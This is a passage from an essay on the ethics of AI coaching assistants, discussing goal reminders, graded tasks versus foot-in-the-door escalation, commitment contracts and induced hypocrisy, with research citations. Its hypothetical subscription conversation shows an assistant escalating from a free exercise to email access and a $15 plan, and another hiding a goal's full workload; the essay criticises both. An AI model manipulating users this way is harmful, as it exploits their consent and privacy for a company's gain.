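Richard Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) is more useful for deciding when to quote. It distinguishes weakness of will from akrasia, which is acting against one's own judgment. People form resolutions because they expect to be tempted later, and they are weak-willed when they revise them too readily. Temptation often changes people's judgment as well as their desires. At ten o'clock on a Tuesday night, Dana may sincerely think a month off would be best, so she isn't acting against her judgment, but she may still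 be weak-willed.

Holton thinks it is generally reasonable not to reconsider a resolution when facing the temptation it was meant to withstand, or when one's judgment is worse than it was when one made it. Reconsidering is reasonable when circumstances have changed so much that the resolution no longer serves its purpose, or when keeping it would cause much more suffering than expected. If Dana resolved to study four evenings a week knowing she would be tired after work, tiredness alone is a poor reason to reconsider, but learning on a placement what nursing involves is a good one.

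This is a better test than abruptness, and an assistant could prepare for it by asking Dana in January what is most likely to make her want to stop. If she answers "being tired after work" and then says in March that she is tired, the assistant has some reason to remind her of her goal. It has no reason to if she instead says in March that she doesn't like nursing.

Holton also distinguishes reconsidering a resolution from rehearsing it, which means recalling the resolution and one's reasons for it without reopening the question. A polite reminder such as "Do you still want to finish by June?" respects Dana's freedom, but it invites her to reconsider when her judgment may be at its worst. "You said you'd be tired on Tuesdays and would want to stop" helps her keep to her resolution, but it gives her less room to say that she no longer has the goal. The assistant can't choose well between the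 two without knowing whether she is tempted to stop or has changed her mind. One option is to use the second kind of message on hard evenings, for users who have asked for it, and to save the open question for a calmer day.

### Does permission in advance settle it?

It would be convenient if Dana could decide all this herself in January by telling the assistant, "When I try to get out of studying, remind me why I'm doing it." Ulysses did something similar when he had his crew tie him to the mast so he could listen to the Sirens without steering towards them.

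If Dana has given this kind of permission, she can't reasonably complain that the assistant had no business quoting her earlier words to her. The reminder also means something different to her, because she arranged it herself rather than a company deciding she needed a push. Without such permission, an assistant should be slower to bring up an old goal. Vaguer permission should count for less, since someone who turns on notifications during set-up hasn't asked the assistant to argue with her.

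An assistant can't tell from Dana's permission whether she still has the goal. She gave the permission in January, when she set the goal, so it may be as out of date as the goal. She also gave it without knowing what the reminders would feel like. Lang concedes that users may find it hard to predict how a highly personal assistant will behave, which weakens their consent to it.

The problem is harder if Dana says in March, "Stop reminding me." This might be the sort of evasion she wanted protection from, so an assistant that took its instructions very literally might keep reminding her. Lang considers letting users choose the rules by which an assistant accepts their changes of mind, but sees a paradox. If a user later wants to change those rules, the assistant has to judge the change by the rules she wants to drop, and approving the change undermines its authority to approve it. Lang also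 compares complete submission to an AI with voluntary slavery, which John Stuart Mill thought self-defeating because it uses a person's freedom to give that freedom up.

For reminders, the assistant can simply follow the user's latest instruction. Ulysses needed ropes because steering onto the rocks would have killed him, and his danger lasted only as long as the song. Dana's temptation might last for weeks, and she would mostly lose time, money and a qualification she could usually come back to. If she wants something firmer, she could ask in advance for a short delay, so that a request to drop the goal takes effect the next morning unless she cancels it. A one-night delay would keep her from dropping the goal because of some bad evenings, and she would still be free in March to give up a goal she set in January.

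### When a reminder is worth sending

Most users won't have given such exact instructions, so the assistant or its designer has to guess. A simple calculation, using values invented for illustration, shows what the guess depends on.

Let p be the chance that Dana still holds the goal, b the benefit of a reminder to her if she does, and c the harm to her if she doesn't. On average, the reminder helps her more than it harms her when p × b > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently when p > c/(b + c).

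The benefit will usually be small, because most reminders change nothing. In the savings experiments, they made the difference for about 3 customers in 100. If finishing the qualification is worth 100 units to Dana and a reminder has a 3% chance of making the difference, b is 3. Suppose that if she has given up nursing, a plain reminder causes only a moment's awkwardness, so c is 1. The threshold is then 1/(3 + 1), or 0.25, and the reminder is worth sending even if she has probably dropped the goal. If the wording makes her feel like a quitter, or keeps her for another month on a course she dislikes, c might be 6. The threshold rises to 6/(3 + 6), or about 0.67, and the assistant should not remind her unless it is fairly sure she still wants to be a nurse.

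How soon a goal becomes too old for a reminder depends on how the assistant words the reminder. Suppose that each month 10% of the people who still hold a goal like Dana's give it up. The chance p that she still holds it is then 0.9 after one month, 0.81 after two, and so on. p stays above the plain reminder's threshold for 13 months, when it is just over 0.25, but drops below the heavy reminder's threshold in the fourth month, when it falls to 0.66.

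Her request in March is evidence too. Suppose 10% of people who still hold such a goal would ask for a month off at this point, compared with 50% of those who have dropped it. By Bayes' rule, her request lowers p from 0.81 to (0.81 × 0.1)/(0.81 × 0.1 + 0.19 × 0.5), or about 0.46. The plain reminder is still worth sending, but the heavy one no longer is. So a coach is most tempted to press harder when the old goal has become a less reliable guide to what the user wants.

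Reminders can also annoy people who still hold their goals, which the calculation has so far left out. If every reminder causes some annoyance, a, whether or not Dana still holds the goal, sending one is worthwhile when p > (a + c)/(b + c). With a = 0.5 and the plain wording, the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.375, so at p = 0.46 one reminder is still worthwhile. A second in the same week will probably do less good. If its benefit is 1 instead of 3, its threshold is 0.75, and the assistant shouldn't send it. If a third has a benefit of 0.4, it isn't worth sending even to someone who certainly holds the goal, because the annoyance outweighs the benefit. The banks' extra messages to customers who were late with a deposit had no detectable effect, which fits this pattern.

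Annoyance also adds up across apps, although each company counts only its own messages. *Designing Social Actors* (Alberts, 2024) describes an imaginary morning on which a woman called Sam hears from a therapy chatbot, a meditation app, a language app and several others before she gets to work. By the time she is on the bus, she feels she has disappointed all of them. She might have welcomed a single message about her Spanish. Unlike a language app, a personal assistant that can see all the notifications on her phone could take the total into account.

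Giving the user an easy way to retire a goal changes the result more than any of these factors. Suppose the assistant plans ten monthly reminders, each with b = 3 and c = 6, ignoring the general annoyance. If Dana can't stop them, the threshold is 0.67, as before. If she can stop them after the first, she gains 30 if she keeps the goal throughout and loses only 6 if she has already dropped it, so the threshold falls to 6/(30 + 6), or about 0.17. A company that wants to send reminders therefore has a good reason to make them easy to stop.

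That only works if people use the opt-out. In the Danish charity's second experiment, 222 people clicked the unsubscribe link, but only 167 completed the next page, which asked them to pick a reason and confirm. Damgaard and Gravert suggest that some of the others changed their minds, but some may have been put off by the question, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how many. If a quarter of people don't finish unsubscribing when a charity asks them to tick a box, a conversation about whether their values have truly changed will probably deter a larger share from opting out.

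The calculation has weaknesses. A company that earns more when Dana keeps studying will be inclined to estimate a high b and a low c. The formula also treats her as either holding the goal or not, when she may want the qualification but not by June. Finally, it averages over people, so at p = 0.3 a reminder with a threshold of 0.25 is worth sending even though seven in ten recipients would be better off without it. That seems tolerable for a mild message, because those recipients lose little, but it would be much harder to defend for a message that hurts.

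### Revising and retiring goals

An assistant can estimate p with less guesswork if it keeps a better record. Along with the goal, it could store the date, Dana's own words, whose idea the goal was, and what obstacles she expected. It should also store the doubts she expresses later and quote them alongside her enthusiasm.

The assistant could also ask at the start when she would like to revisit the goal, and raise it then rather than in reply to a request. That is the right time to ask an open question about whether she still wants the qualification. If she ignores the question, the assistant should remind her less often and eventually stop. Many apps instead send more messages to users who stop responding, even though silence is some evidence that they have lost interest.

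Dropping a goal should take one step and no explanation. The assistant may need to ask whether Dana wants to pause, change or end the goal so it can keep her calendar accurate, but it shouldn't question her right to do so. Changing a goal should be as easy as ending it, because someone who could have managed two evenings a week may give up if the only other choice is four.

Once a user has ended a goal, the assistant shouldn't bring it up again unless she does. This depends partly on how the assistant stores information. If it deletes a saved goal but can still search the conversation the goal came from, it may find the goal again later and, for example, suggest a nursing course to a user who has given up on becoming a nurse.

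The order of the reply also matters. The assistant could clear Dana's month first and then write, "Done. You'd planned to finish the qualification by June. Do you want to keep that date, move it, or drop it?" This probably leads fewer people to keep studying than a reminder before the change would, because the evenings have already been cleared. But it still reminds Dana of a plan she may have lost sight of, and she can restore the evenings if it matters to her. She can then compare her choice with her goal and change either, which one might call reflective self-alignment.

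## When is a small first commitment help, and when is it escalation?

Suppose Dana answers that she wants to keep the June date but can't face the textbook after a day at work. The assistant suggests ten minutes on Tuesday. A good tutor would probably suggest the same, and so would a salesman who wanted her to agree to something bigger next week.

### Why starting small works

In therapy and rehabilitation, the tutor's method is called graded tasks. The therapist sets a task the person can almost certainly do, then makes it harder as she succeeds. Dana would study for ten minutes, then twenty, then an hour. This builds self-efficacy, a person's confidence that she can do a particular thing. Albert Bandura, the psychologist who introduced the term, argued that people gain this confidence mainly by succeeding, so a first task that is too hard can leave someone worse off than no task.

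Even a small task needs a time to be done, and people who intend to do it often haven't chosen one. Prestwich et al. (2015) report that across 422 studies with 82,107 participants, people's intentions explained an average of 28% of the variance in their behaviour. That is a large effect by the usual standards, but it leaves most of the variance unexplained. Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer observe in *Goal Implementation* that even very motivated people sometimes fail to act on their goals.

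An implementation intention is a plan that ties an action to a cue, such as "If it is seven o'clock, I open the textbook." If Dana only resolves to study more, she has to decide every evening when to start, and at seven there is usually something else to do. With the plan, she has already decided. She is also more likely to notice the cue and can then start with less deliberation.

*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests of such plans and found an average effect of d = 0.65. A larger analysis by Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer in 2024 covered 642 tests and found a smaller average effect, which The Behavioral Scientist, an online publication, gives as 0.36. That is still a good result for the effort of writing one sentence. If results follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with a plan would do better than one without about 60%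 of the time, compared with 68% under the older figure.

In the newer analysis, effects were larger when plans had an if-then form, when people rehearsed them, and when people were highly motivated to reach the goal. So a plan probably helps Dana most if she still wants the qualification, and less if she has lost interest in nursing. The foot-in-the-door technique doesn't require people to want the outcome beforehand, as with Freedman and Fraser's householders, who had never wanted a billboard.

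### Telling the two apart

Those householders also didn't know that a larger request was coming. It served the researchers' purposes, and they held it back until the small request had made people more likely to agree. Graded tasks, by contrast, lead towards something the person herself wants, and she can usually see where they are going.

The psychology doesn't separate them so neatly. Ten minutes of study may make Dana see herself as someone who studies, which is how a small favour is supposed to work on a householder, and a good tutor would be delighted. It is more useful to look at how the steps fit together, with four questions:

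- Whose target do the later steps serve?
- Did the assistant disclose that target, and roughly what reaching it would take, at the start?
- Can Dana refuse any step without losing something or having to defend herself?
- Does the assistant use her first yes as a reason for the second?

A company that openly sells Dana a study plan is serving its own target and isn't necessarily doing anything wrong. But whose target it serves affects how much it has to disclose. Dana can guess that ten minutes of study on Tuesday may lead to more study, but not that it leads to a request to read her email.

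Whether a user can refuse freely depends on what happens after she says no. Telling her "it's up to you" doesn't show that she can, since those words can raise compliance. She is less free to refuse if the assistant asks again the next morning, withdraws a feature or asks why.

A coach has to be able to mention what happened last week, so the question about the first yes needs some care. "You managed ten minutes on Tuesday, so twenty may be realistic" uses Tuesday as evidence of what Dana can do. "You said yes to Tuesday, so let's add Thursday" treats it as an obligation. One way to check is to ask what the assistant would suggest if Tuesday had gone badly. If it would suggest something smaller, it is using Tuesday as evidence, but if it would find a reason to ask for more anyway, it is mentioning Tuesday only to apply pressure.

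### Ten minutes towards June

In a hypothetical six-turn conversation, Dana begins by writing, "I still want June, but I can't face four evenings." The assistant replies, "You could restart with ten minutes on Tuesday. If that goes well, we'd build up to three evenings a week by the end of April. That may not be enough for June, so we'd look at the date again then. Or you could leave the month clear." The later steps serve the goal she has just restated. She knows roughly how far they go and that they may not be enough for June, and she can refuse without losing anything because her month is already clear.

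When Dana answers, "OK, ten minutes," she agrees to the first step of a plan she has seen, without committing to the rest. The assistant then asks, "What will tell you it's time to start?" Answering requires her to be more specific but not to study any longer. In the fifth turn she writes, "If it's seven o'clock, I open the textbook," which is an implementation intention in her own words.

The assistant first asks for more in the sixth turn, a week later: "You said Tuesday's ten minutes went fine. The next step was twenty. Do you want twenty, ten again, or a week off?" It mentions her first session as evidence and lets her decline without an excuse. She heard about the larger step at the start. If she takes the week off and the assistant asks again on Wednesday, it will have failed to respect her refusal, however well it worded this message.

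### Ten minutes towards a subscription

In another conversation, the assistant writes first, asking Dana, "Shall I find you one easy ten-minute exercise for Tuesday?" The company has designed the exchange to end in a subscription, but nothing in the message hints at that, and a tutor could have written the same words. So when Dana answers "Sure," she is agreeing only to one exercise.

In the third turn the assistant writes, "Great, you've made a start! To pick the right moment, I'll need to read your email and see your location. You want to get back on track, so shall I switch those on?" Dana has already agreed to Tuesday, and the assistant needs neither permission to find a ten-minute exercise. Her email might mention a change of shift, but that benefit is speculative, and she had no warning of the request. The message also uses her agreement to an exercise as a reason to share her data.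 She replies, "I suppose so." A careful assistant would respond to her hesitation by explaining what it would read and offering to continue without the access.

In the fifth turn, the assistant says, "Your exercise is ready, and I've built a full plan around it. It's part of Premium, at $15 a month. You've already done the hard part, so don't lose it now. Start today?" This fails on all four questions. The sale serves the company, and the assistant had not mentioned a price before. The assistant cites her earlier agreement as a reason to pay, and she appears to lose the exercise if she refuses. This is also a low-ball, because the exercise seemed free when she accepted it.

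Dana ends the conversation with "Can I just have the exercise?" If the assistant only gives her the exercise, it will still be able to read her email, because she granted access two turns earlier for a plan she has now declined. Unlike ten minutes of study, a permission continues until somebody remembers to withdraw it. The assistant should therefore offer to switch off the access when it gives her the exercise.

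An honest sales pitch would fit in one message: "I can find you an exercise for free. I can also build a full plan, which costs $15 a month and works better if I can read your email. Would you like either?" Dana might still buy the plan, but she would know the price before she agreed to anything. Fewer people would probably buy the plan this way, so a company that chooses messages only by how much they sell is unlikely to choose this one.

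The two ten-minute suggestions are nearly interchangeable, so escalation is hard to catch by reviewing messages one at a time. A reviewer needs to see the whole sequence or the instructions behind it.

### A target she shares but would have refused

The four questions give mixed answers when the assistant hides a target that is Dana's own. Suppose the course needs another 120 hours of study and twelve weeks are left, so she needs to study ten hours a week. The assistant predicts that if it tells her this, she will call June impossible and stop. So it asks for one hour in the first week and a little more each week, and never mentions the total. She passes in June and is thrilled.

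The steps served her goal, she could have refused any of them, and the assistant never held an earlier yes against her. Its only failure was not telling her what the goal would take, and there is a reasonable defence of that. Her refusal in March would have been based on a poor forecast, made when she was tired and had lost confidence. By May she knew much better what she could manage. Human coaches sometimes don't tell clients how daunting a programme is, and their clients thank them for it.

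But a gentle start before a fixed deadline means longer weeks later. If Dana's weekly hours rise evenly from one and must total 120 over 12 weeks, she has to work 19 hours in the last week, because (1 + 19)/2 × 12 = 120. The assistant has hidden a week with almost twice the hours of the one she would have refused. It also comes when she has put in the most work and would find it hardest to stop.

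Her happiness in June is weak evidence in the assistant's favour, because people who finish are more likely to be glad they started. Someone who gives up after nine weeks on the same schedule has spent about 68 hours and has no qualification. If she had known the total in March, she might have moved the exam to the autumn. She may also have had a good reason to refuse, since the hours would come out of her time with her son, and she can weigh that better than the assistant can.

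The assistant can spare Dana the details while telling her that they exist. It could write, "I've worked out what your June goal would take, and it gets much more demanding than this. Do you want the numbers now, or just this week's step?" If Dana chooses not to see the numbers, she has agreed to have them withheld and can ask for them at any time. If even this warning discourages her, the assistant should accept that. Some people who would have finished and been glad will give up, which is a real loss, but the assistant can't reliably identify them in advance.

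### When the assistant supplies the commitment

In the better conversation, Dana chose the goal and wrote the plan. An assistant can do both for her, and two experiments suggest what happens when assistants do more of the work.

In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, Schimpf, Maier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 543 people in Britain to one of five chatbots, which each person used to set one goal and make an if-then plan for it. (Schimpf also led the career-coach trial.) The simplest chatbot worked like a form, explaining what makes a good goal and a good plan and then recording the answers. Another guided people through scripted steps. The other three used GPT-4o to add examples suited to the user's goal, feedback on whatever was missing, or both.

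Guidance and feedback improved the goals and if-then plans people wrote. Independent raters scored how specific each goal was from 0 to 4, and the average was 2.15 with the form, 2.74 with guidance, and 3.41 with guidance and feedback. The quality of the if-then plans, scored on the same 0 to 4 range, averaged 0.85, 2.11 and 3.29 in those three conditions. Adding tailored examples to guidance alone made no detectable difference.

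People were no more committed to these better goals. On a five-point scale, average commitment was 4.22 with the form and between 3.93 and 4.06 with the other four chatbots. Intention to act on the plan was also about half a standard deviation lower with the most elaborate chatbot than with the form. The paper's main text gives the difference in commitment between these two groups as −0.10, which isn't significant, but its appendix gives −0.24 (p = 0.005). The appendix is more likely to be right, because the group averages differ by 0.26.

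Schimpf and colleagues point out that lower commitment may not be a bad outcome. Someone who wants to run a marathon may be less keen once a chatbot has made her work out which mornings she will train, and she may be better off learning this early. Alternatively, the chatbots may have left people feeling less in charge of their own goals. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it didn't follow up to see what people did.

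In the other experiment, the AI wrote the goals for half the participants. In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) asked 470 American adults to write at least 100 words about their past year. Half then wrote three goals of their own. The others had to retype, word for word, three goals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had drafted from what they wrote.

The AI's goals were better formed than the ones people wrote themselves. Another language model rated how specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound the goals were, and the AI's averaged 4.69 out of 5, compared with 3.70 for people's own. Human raters who checked a sample agreed. But people felt much less that the AI's goals were their own. This feeling, called psychological ownership, averaged 4.19 on a seven-point scale for the AI's goals and 6.22 for people's own (d = 1.38). Commitment was also lower for the AI's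 goals, at 4.53 compared with 6.05 (d = 1.19).

Two weeks later, 332 people came back and reported whether they had taken at least one concrete step towards each goal. Of those who had written their own goals, 72.8% had acted on two or more, compared with 46.6% of those with AI-written goals. The 26-point gap has a 95% interval of roughly 16 to 36 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Chi and colleagues conclude that authorship caused the difference in action, but the AI also chose the goals. The questions about the past year were deliberately neutral about goals, so the model had to guess what each person wanted, and nobody could reject or edit its guesses. People gave the AI's goals an average rating of 4.92 for reflecting "what I truly want", compared with 6.30 for goals they wrote themselves. Some of the gap in action may therefore come from people not wanting to pursue the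 AI's goals, however well they were worded. People writing their own goals could also pick something they were already doing, which would make it easy to report a concrete step within two weeks. The experiment excluded people who had already set New Year's resolutions, but it didn't screen out people who already did things like go to the gym.

In the researchers' analysis, ownership accounted for about a third of the effect on action. They stress that they measured ownership before anyone could act, but that doesn't rule out a common cause. A goal that suits someone is likely both to feel like her own and to get done.

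Dana has told her assistant what she wants, which gives it an advantage over GPT-5.2 in this experiment. If it reworded her own goal more precisely, she would probably lose less ownership than these participants did, but this is a guess because nobody in the experiment edited a goal with the AI. Chi and colleagues recommend that users write the first draft and let the AI suggest revisions. The feedback chatbot in the British experiment did something similar. It asked about missing details and let people write their own answers, yet commitment was still about 0.4 standard deviations lower than with the form. The two experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but letting the user write may reduce the loss without removing it.

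When AI wrote people's goals, the drop in commitment that the analysis attributed to lost ownership was about 55% larger for people one standard deviation below average in general confidence in their own abilities than for people one standard deviation above. An assistant is likely to offer less confident users more help, but writing their goals for them seems to be the wrong kind of help.

When the assistant asks Dana to set aside twenty minutes on Tuesday, it has chosen the day, the length and the task, and she has only agreed. These results suggest that such a commitment may not influence her much. Asking "What could you manage this week?" lets her choose more of the plan herself. If her answer is vague, the assistant can ask when she will do it.

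A company could use the same finding to sell. If people act more readily on what they have put in their own words, an assistant built to sell subscriptions might first ask Dana to type why investing in her future matters to her. She might then feel that subscribing was her own idea. That sense of ownership is good for Dana when she has chosen the goal, but it also makes escalation toward a goal she hasn't chosen more effective.

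### Yes to the wrong commitment

Full disclosure doesn't guarantee that a commitment will serve the person who makes it. John studied this with a bank in the Philippines in *When Commitment Fails* (2018). Marketers visited people in low-income areas, helped them draw up a savings plan for an expense such as school fees, and offered them an ordinary account with 100 pesos in it. At the end of the visit, the marketers invited a randomly chosen half to make the plan binding. Anyone who accepted promised regular deposits and chose a penalty that would go to charity if they fell three deposits behind.

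The offer does well on the four questions. The target was the client's own, she knew the terms before she signed, and most people refused the offer. The visit did move from a free account to a binding contract. But everyone in the study got the account and the invitation to make a plan, so the experiment can't show whether those steps made people more willing to sign.

Of the 423 people who heard the offer, 114 (27%) opened a binding account. Of those, 51 completed their plan and 63 (55%) defaulted and paid a penalty, usually 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. Thirty-one lost everything they had deposited.

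Bad luck doesn't explain this well. Emergencies such as illness or job loss affected about 3% of people a week, but 35 of the 114 clients stopped right after the opening deposit. John thinks many had misjudged themselves. Four in five chose the smallest penalty the bank allowed, which was apparently too small to make them save, though still a painful loss when they didn't.

Yet the offer raised average savings at the bank by 429 pesos, while the group without it saved an average of 27. Two-thirds of the clients who succeeded signed up for a second round. So people gained on average, even though most of those who accepted the offer paid a penalty. An assistant that measures average progress could miss the same pattern among its users.

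This failure rate is not unusual. Innovations for Poverty Action summarises John's review of similar studies, in which often more than half of the people who accepted a commitment didn't follow through. Failing isn't always harmful, since a smoker who breaks a pledge may still have smoked less for a while. But some commitments cost money whether or not they work. John cites research on American gym members who chose flat-fee contracts, went too seldom to justify them, and lost an average of $600 per membership. Dana could make the same mistake with the $15 plan if she subscribed hoping that paying would force her to study.

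Accepting a commitment also doesn't show that someone needs one. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered commitment contracts in a gym attendance experiment with 1,248 people. The contracts had no financial upside, so a person with no self-control problem had no reason to want one. Many people accepted a contract to go more often, and it got them to exercise more. But about half of them also accepted a contract to go less often, and it is hard to see how both could help the same person. Some may have misunderstood the offer or agreed because the proposal sounded sensible. Accepting a contract also had little to do with how much trouble people had sticking to their plans.

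So if Dana agrees to a commitment that the assistant proposes, the assistant doesn't learn much about whether the commitment is good for her. It could learn more by waiting. In the Philippines, clients were to pay their opening deposit a week after signing, and 45 of the 159 who signed never paid it. They had time to think away from the marketer and could back out without losing anything. An assistant could similarly treat a new commitment as provisional for a few days, particularly if it involves money.

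The AI coach could also tell Dana how often people keep the commitment she is about to make. When Carrera and colleagues gave people information that made them more aware of the gap between their plans and their behaviour, fewer wanted a contract. Dana might reasonably decide to try studying for two weeks before she pays for anything.

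## May an assistant point out that a choice contradicts a goal?

If Dana tries two weeks of study before she pays for anything, her assistant will have a record of what she planned and what she did, and the two may not match. Pointing out a mismatch goes further than reminding her of the goal. Psychologists have tested a procedure called induced hypocrisy, which confronts people with this kind of mismatch. Motivational interviewing instead tries to get people to notice and describe it themselves.

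### Preaching, then remembering

Induced hypocrisy has two steps. A person speaks up for a standard she already accepts, for instance by recording a video or signing a poster, and she recalls recent times she failed to meet it. Together, these steps make her aware that she isn't doing what she advocates, and she can stop feeling like a hypocrite by starting to meet the standard.

The first experiments were about condom use. *Overcoming denial and increasing the intention to use condoms* (Aronson, Fried and Stone, 1991) reported that students who recalled their own failures to use condoms and then urged others to use them had stronger intentions to use them than students in the comparison groups. Because people don't always act on their intentions, Jeff Stone and colleagues measured condom purchases in 1994. Some students made a speech in favour of condoms, some listed their own lapses, some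 did both and some did neither. Those who did both bought more condoms than any of the other three groups, according to Fointiat's *Being Together in a Situation of Induced Hypocrisy* (2008).

Dickerson, Thibodeau and colleagues (1992), in *Using Cognitive Dissonance to Encourage Water Conservation*, used the same design at a campus recreation centre. Some people answered questions about the water they had wasted, some signed a flyer urging others to take shorter showers, and some did both. A researcher then secretly timed their showers. Stanford SPARQ's *Revealing Hypocrisy Boosts Water Conservation* gives the averages as 5 minutes with neither step, 4 minutes with one, and 3 minutes 41 seconds with both. One step alone accounted for 60 of the 79 seconds saved with both, so these averages don't support the theory's claim that the combination produces most of the effect.

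*Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy* (Priolo, Pelt and colleagues, 2019) combined 29 published and nine unpublished studies. The procedure increased both intentions and behaviour compared with control groups. Recalling lapses without advocating anything could apparently do the same. Too few studies had measured discomfort to show whether the procedure causes it, as an explanation based on cognitive dissonance would predict. *Consistent or inconsistent?* (Bosone, Chevrier and Zenasni, 2022) cites from this meta-analysis an average correlation of 0.35 with intentions (95% interval 0.22 to 0.46), across 19 studies of 1,127 people. That is about twice the figure for the foot-in-the-door technique. If intentions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who went through the procedure would have a stronger intention than one who didn't about 70% of the time. This correlation doesn't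 measure how much behaviour changes.

Individual studies are often too small to show much. Fointiat asked French students to volunteer to hand out road-safety flyers. Four of 25 agreed when she simply asked, six of 24 after writing in favour of the driving rules, and eight of 24 after writing and then listing their own offences. The first and third groups differ by 17 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about −6 to 41. In a further group, students made the case for the rules together before each listed their offences privately, and 14 of 22 volunteered. No group discussed the rules without listing offences, so the discussion alone may explain the higher rate.

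### Whose standard is it?

In *Subjective Norm Rather Than Social Norm in the Induced-Hypocrisy Paradigm*, Mauduy and Mange (2023) tried to strengthen the first step in a study of 191 pupils, aged about 14, at two schools in Normandy. One group listed reasons why society disapproves of bullying. Another listed reasons why the teachers and staff at school disapprove of it. Psychologists call what the people who matter to you expect a subjective norm. Both groups then answered questions about times they had stood by while someone was bullied. A third group did neither step.

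On a five-point scale, the pupils' intention to help victims averaged 3.31 in the third group, 3.49 after the reasons about society and 3.68 after the reasons about teachers. The averages were similar a month later. The upward trend across the three groups was statistically significant (p = 0.004), but the average was only about 0.23 standard deviations higher after the reasons about teachers than after those about society, and a rough 95% interval for that difference (−0.03 to 0.49) just includes zero. The researchers assigned eight whole classes to the three groups, so one unusually kind class could have shifted its group's average. They measured only what pupils said they would do.

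*When combining injunctive and descriptive norms strengthens the hypocrisy effect* (Mauduy, Priolo and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier experiment in which French students saw charts from an invented survey of their university and recalled times they had avoided or criticised foreigners. Students who learned either that most of their peers didn't discriminate or that most disapproved of discrimination offered an anti-discrimination group an average of 25 to 30 minutes of their time. Those who learned both offered 45 minutes, and a control group offered 10.5. With 80 students in four groups, the exact figures are unreliable.

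Both experiments strengthened the procedure by involving other people. An assistant could do the same by telling Dana that her employer is counting on her, or that most students on her course manage four evenings. She might study more, but her own reasons for wanting to be a nurse would be no stronger, and the added motivation would be the controlled kind, which Deci and Ryan think lasts less well.

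Nearly all this research concerns standards that society already approves of, such as safe sex, careful driving and saving water. No such standard covers whether Dana should qualify by June. Fointiat points out that researchers first described participants as advocating what they believed, and later as advocating what society approves of, as though these were the same.

### When people change the standard instead

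Someone who feels like a hypocrite can also feel better by deciding that the standard is too strict or that the lapse is trivial. *Saying, But Not Doing*, an experiment on induced hypocrisy, calls the second response trivialisation. The experiment varied whether people first had a chance to change their behaviour or to play down what they had done.

The procedure sometimes backfires. *The Hypocrisy Trap* (Hallsworth, 2025) describes a study in Paris in which shoppers signed a poster against plastic bags. Those who were then asked to recall using plastic bags took more of them at the checkout than those who had only signed.

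Bosone and colleagues studied what people tell themselves when reminded that they have fallen short. About 220 French adults read a text on carbon emissions and everyone's responsibility for them. One group then rated how often they had failed in the past month to do six things, such as eating less meat or driving less. Compared with people who only read the text, this group felt worse (2.66 against 1.93 on a five-point scale of negative emotions) and agreed more that changing their lives was unnecessary (2.62 against 1.94 on a seven-point scale). Both groups had the same intention to do better, at 5.39 out of 7.

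That result may be unusually poor because people read someone else's opinion instead of stating their own, and rated their excuses just before their intentions. Six failures may also have been too many, since Fointiat reports elsewhere that the effect disappeared when people recalled many serious transgressions. But a coaching app could easily make all these mistakes by following a paragraph on the benefits of exercise with a list of missed workouts.

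Praise was also risky. A third group rated how often they had succeeded at the same six things, and came to agree more strongly that they had already done enough. Their intentions were lower too, at 4.91, though the difference could be due to chance.

In these experiments, giving up the standard counts as a failure, which is reasonable when the standard is using condoms. But if Dana's assistant confronts her and she answers, "June was never realistic," she may be making an excuse or seeing her situation clearly for the first time. An assistant that measured its success by whether she went back to her desk would count her answer as a failure either way.

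Hallsworth recommends raising a lapse privately and supportively, since people who lose face tend to defend themselves. He cites an Australian study in which a message about phone use while driving worked better online than face to face. An assistant is well placed to follow this advice, but the effect may not last. In a Vietnamese study he describes, children who had just recorded a message against eating too much sugar were less likely to choose sweetened milk than children who had watched a video about transport. A 15-minute questionnaire between the recording and the choice weakened the effect. Such a brief effect might get Dana through one Tuesday evening, but it is a bad basis for a decision about a course that lasts until June, because she would be deciding in the few minutes when the discomfort is strongest.

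### Letting the person find the gap

People who aren't pursuing a goal usually have reasons both for and against pursuing it. If a counsellor argues for change, the client tends to argue against it, and hears herself doing so. In motivational interviewing, the counsellor therefore asks open questions and replies mostly with reflections, which are statements that repeat or slightly extend what the client has said. Part of this process is helping the client see a gap between what she is doing and what she values, which Miller and Rollnick call developing discrepancy.

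Suppose Dana tells a counsellor that she has hardly opened the textbook. When the counsellor asks what drew her to nursing, she says she remembers how the nurses treated her when her son was born. Later the counsellor says, "The evenings feel impossible at the moment, and you'd like to look after people the way those nurses looked after you." This is a double-sided reflection, which joins two things Dana has said with "and" and leaves her to decide whether they conflict.

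The counsellor listens for change talk, which is anything the client says in favour of changing, such as a wish ("I'd love to finish"), a reason, confidence that she could do it or, best of all, a definite intention. The counsellor asks for more detail about change talk and briefly acknowledges sustain talk, which is anything the client says in favour of staying put. People are supposed to talk themselves into change this way, much as self-perception theory would predict, and they can't dismiss the reasons as the counsellor's opinion.

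So this method also uses consistency. The main differences from induced hypocrisy are who draws the conclusion and that it leaves out the list of failures. The order of a double-sided reflection can also affect the result. Counsellors often end with the side that favours change, because clients tend to continue from the last thing they heard.

Miller and Rollnick warn counsellors who have a personal stake, and they also describe counselling with neutrality for decisions such as whether to donate a kidney. In these cases the counsellor should not favour either answer and gives both the same attention. Deciding whether to become a nurse seems closer to this kind of decision than to giving up smoking. An assistant following this approach would ask Dana as much about the placement she disliked as about the nurses she admired. Once she had decided to go on, it could reasonably help her talk about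 how to do so.

### Coaches built on the method

Researchers at Stanford have built two exercise coaches based on motivational interviewing. For the first, *GPTCoach*, Jörke, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 health professionals and 10 possible clients. They concluded that a coach should avoid prescribing, fit its advice to the person's circumstances and never sound judgemental. They then built a chatbot on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and had 16 people each talk to it once, using three months of their own activity data.

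Trained coders rated 93% of the chatbot's coded behaviour as consistent with motivational interviewing or neutral, a better result than GPT-4 achieved without the special design. Since neutral remarks count towards the 93%, the figure mostly shows that the chatbot rarely did what the method forbids, such as confronting people. About one remark in 14 still broke the rules, which would happen several times in a long conversation. The chatbot was less reliable with the activity data and sometimes failed to mention it, which leaves it poorly equipped to tell people when their activity conflicts with their goal.

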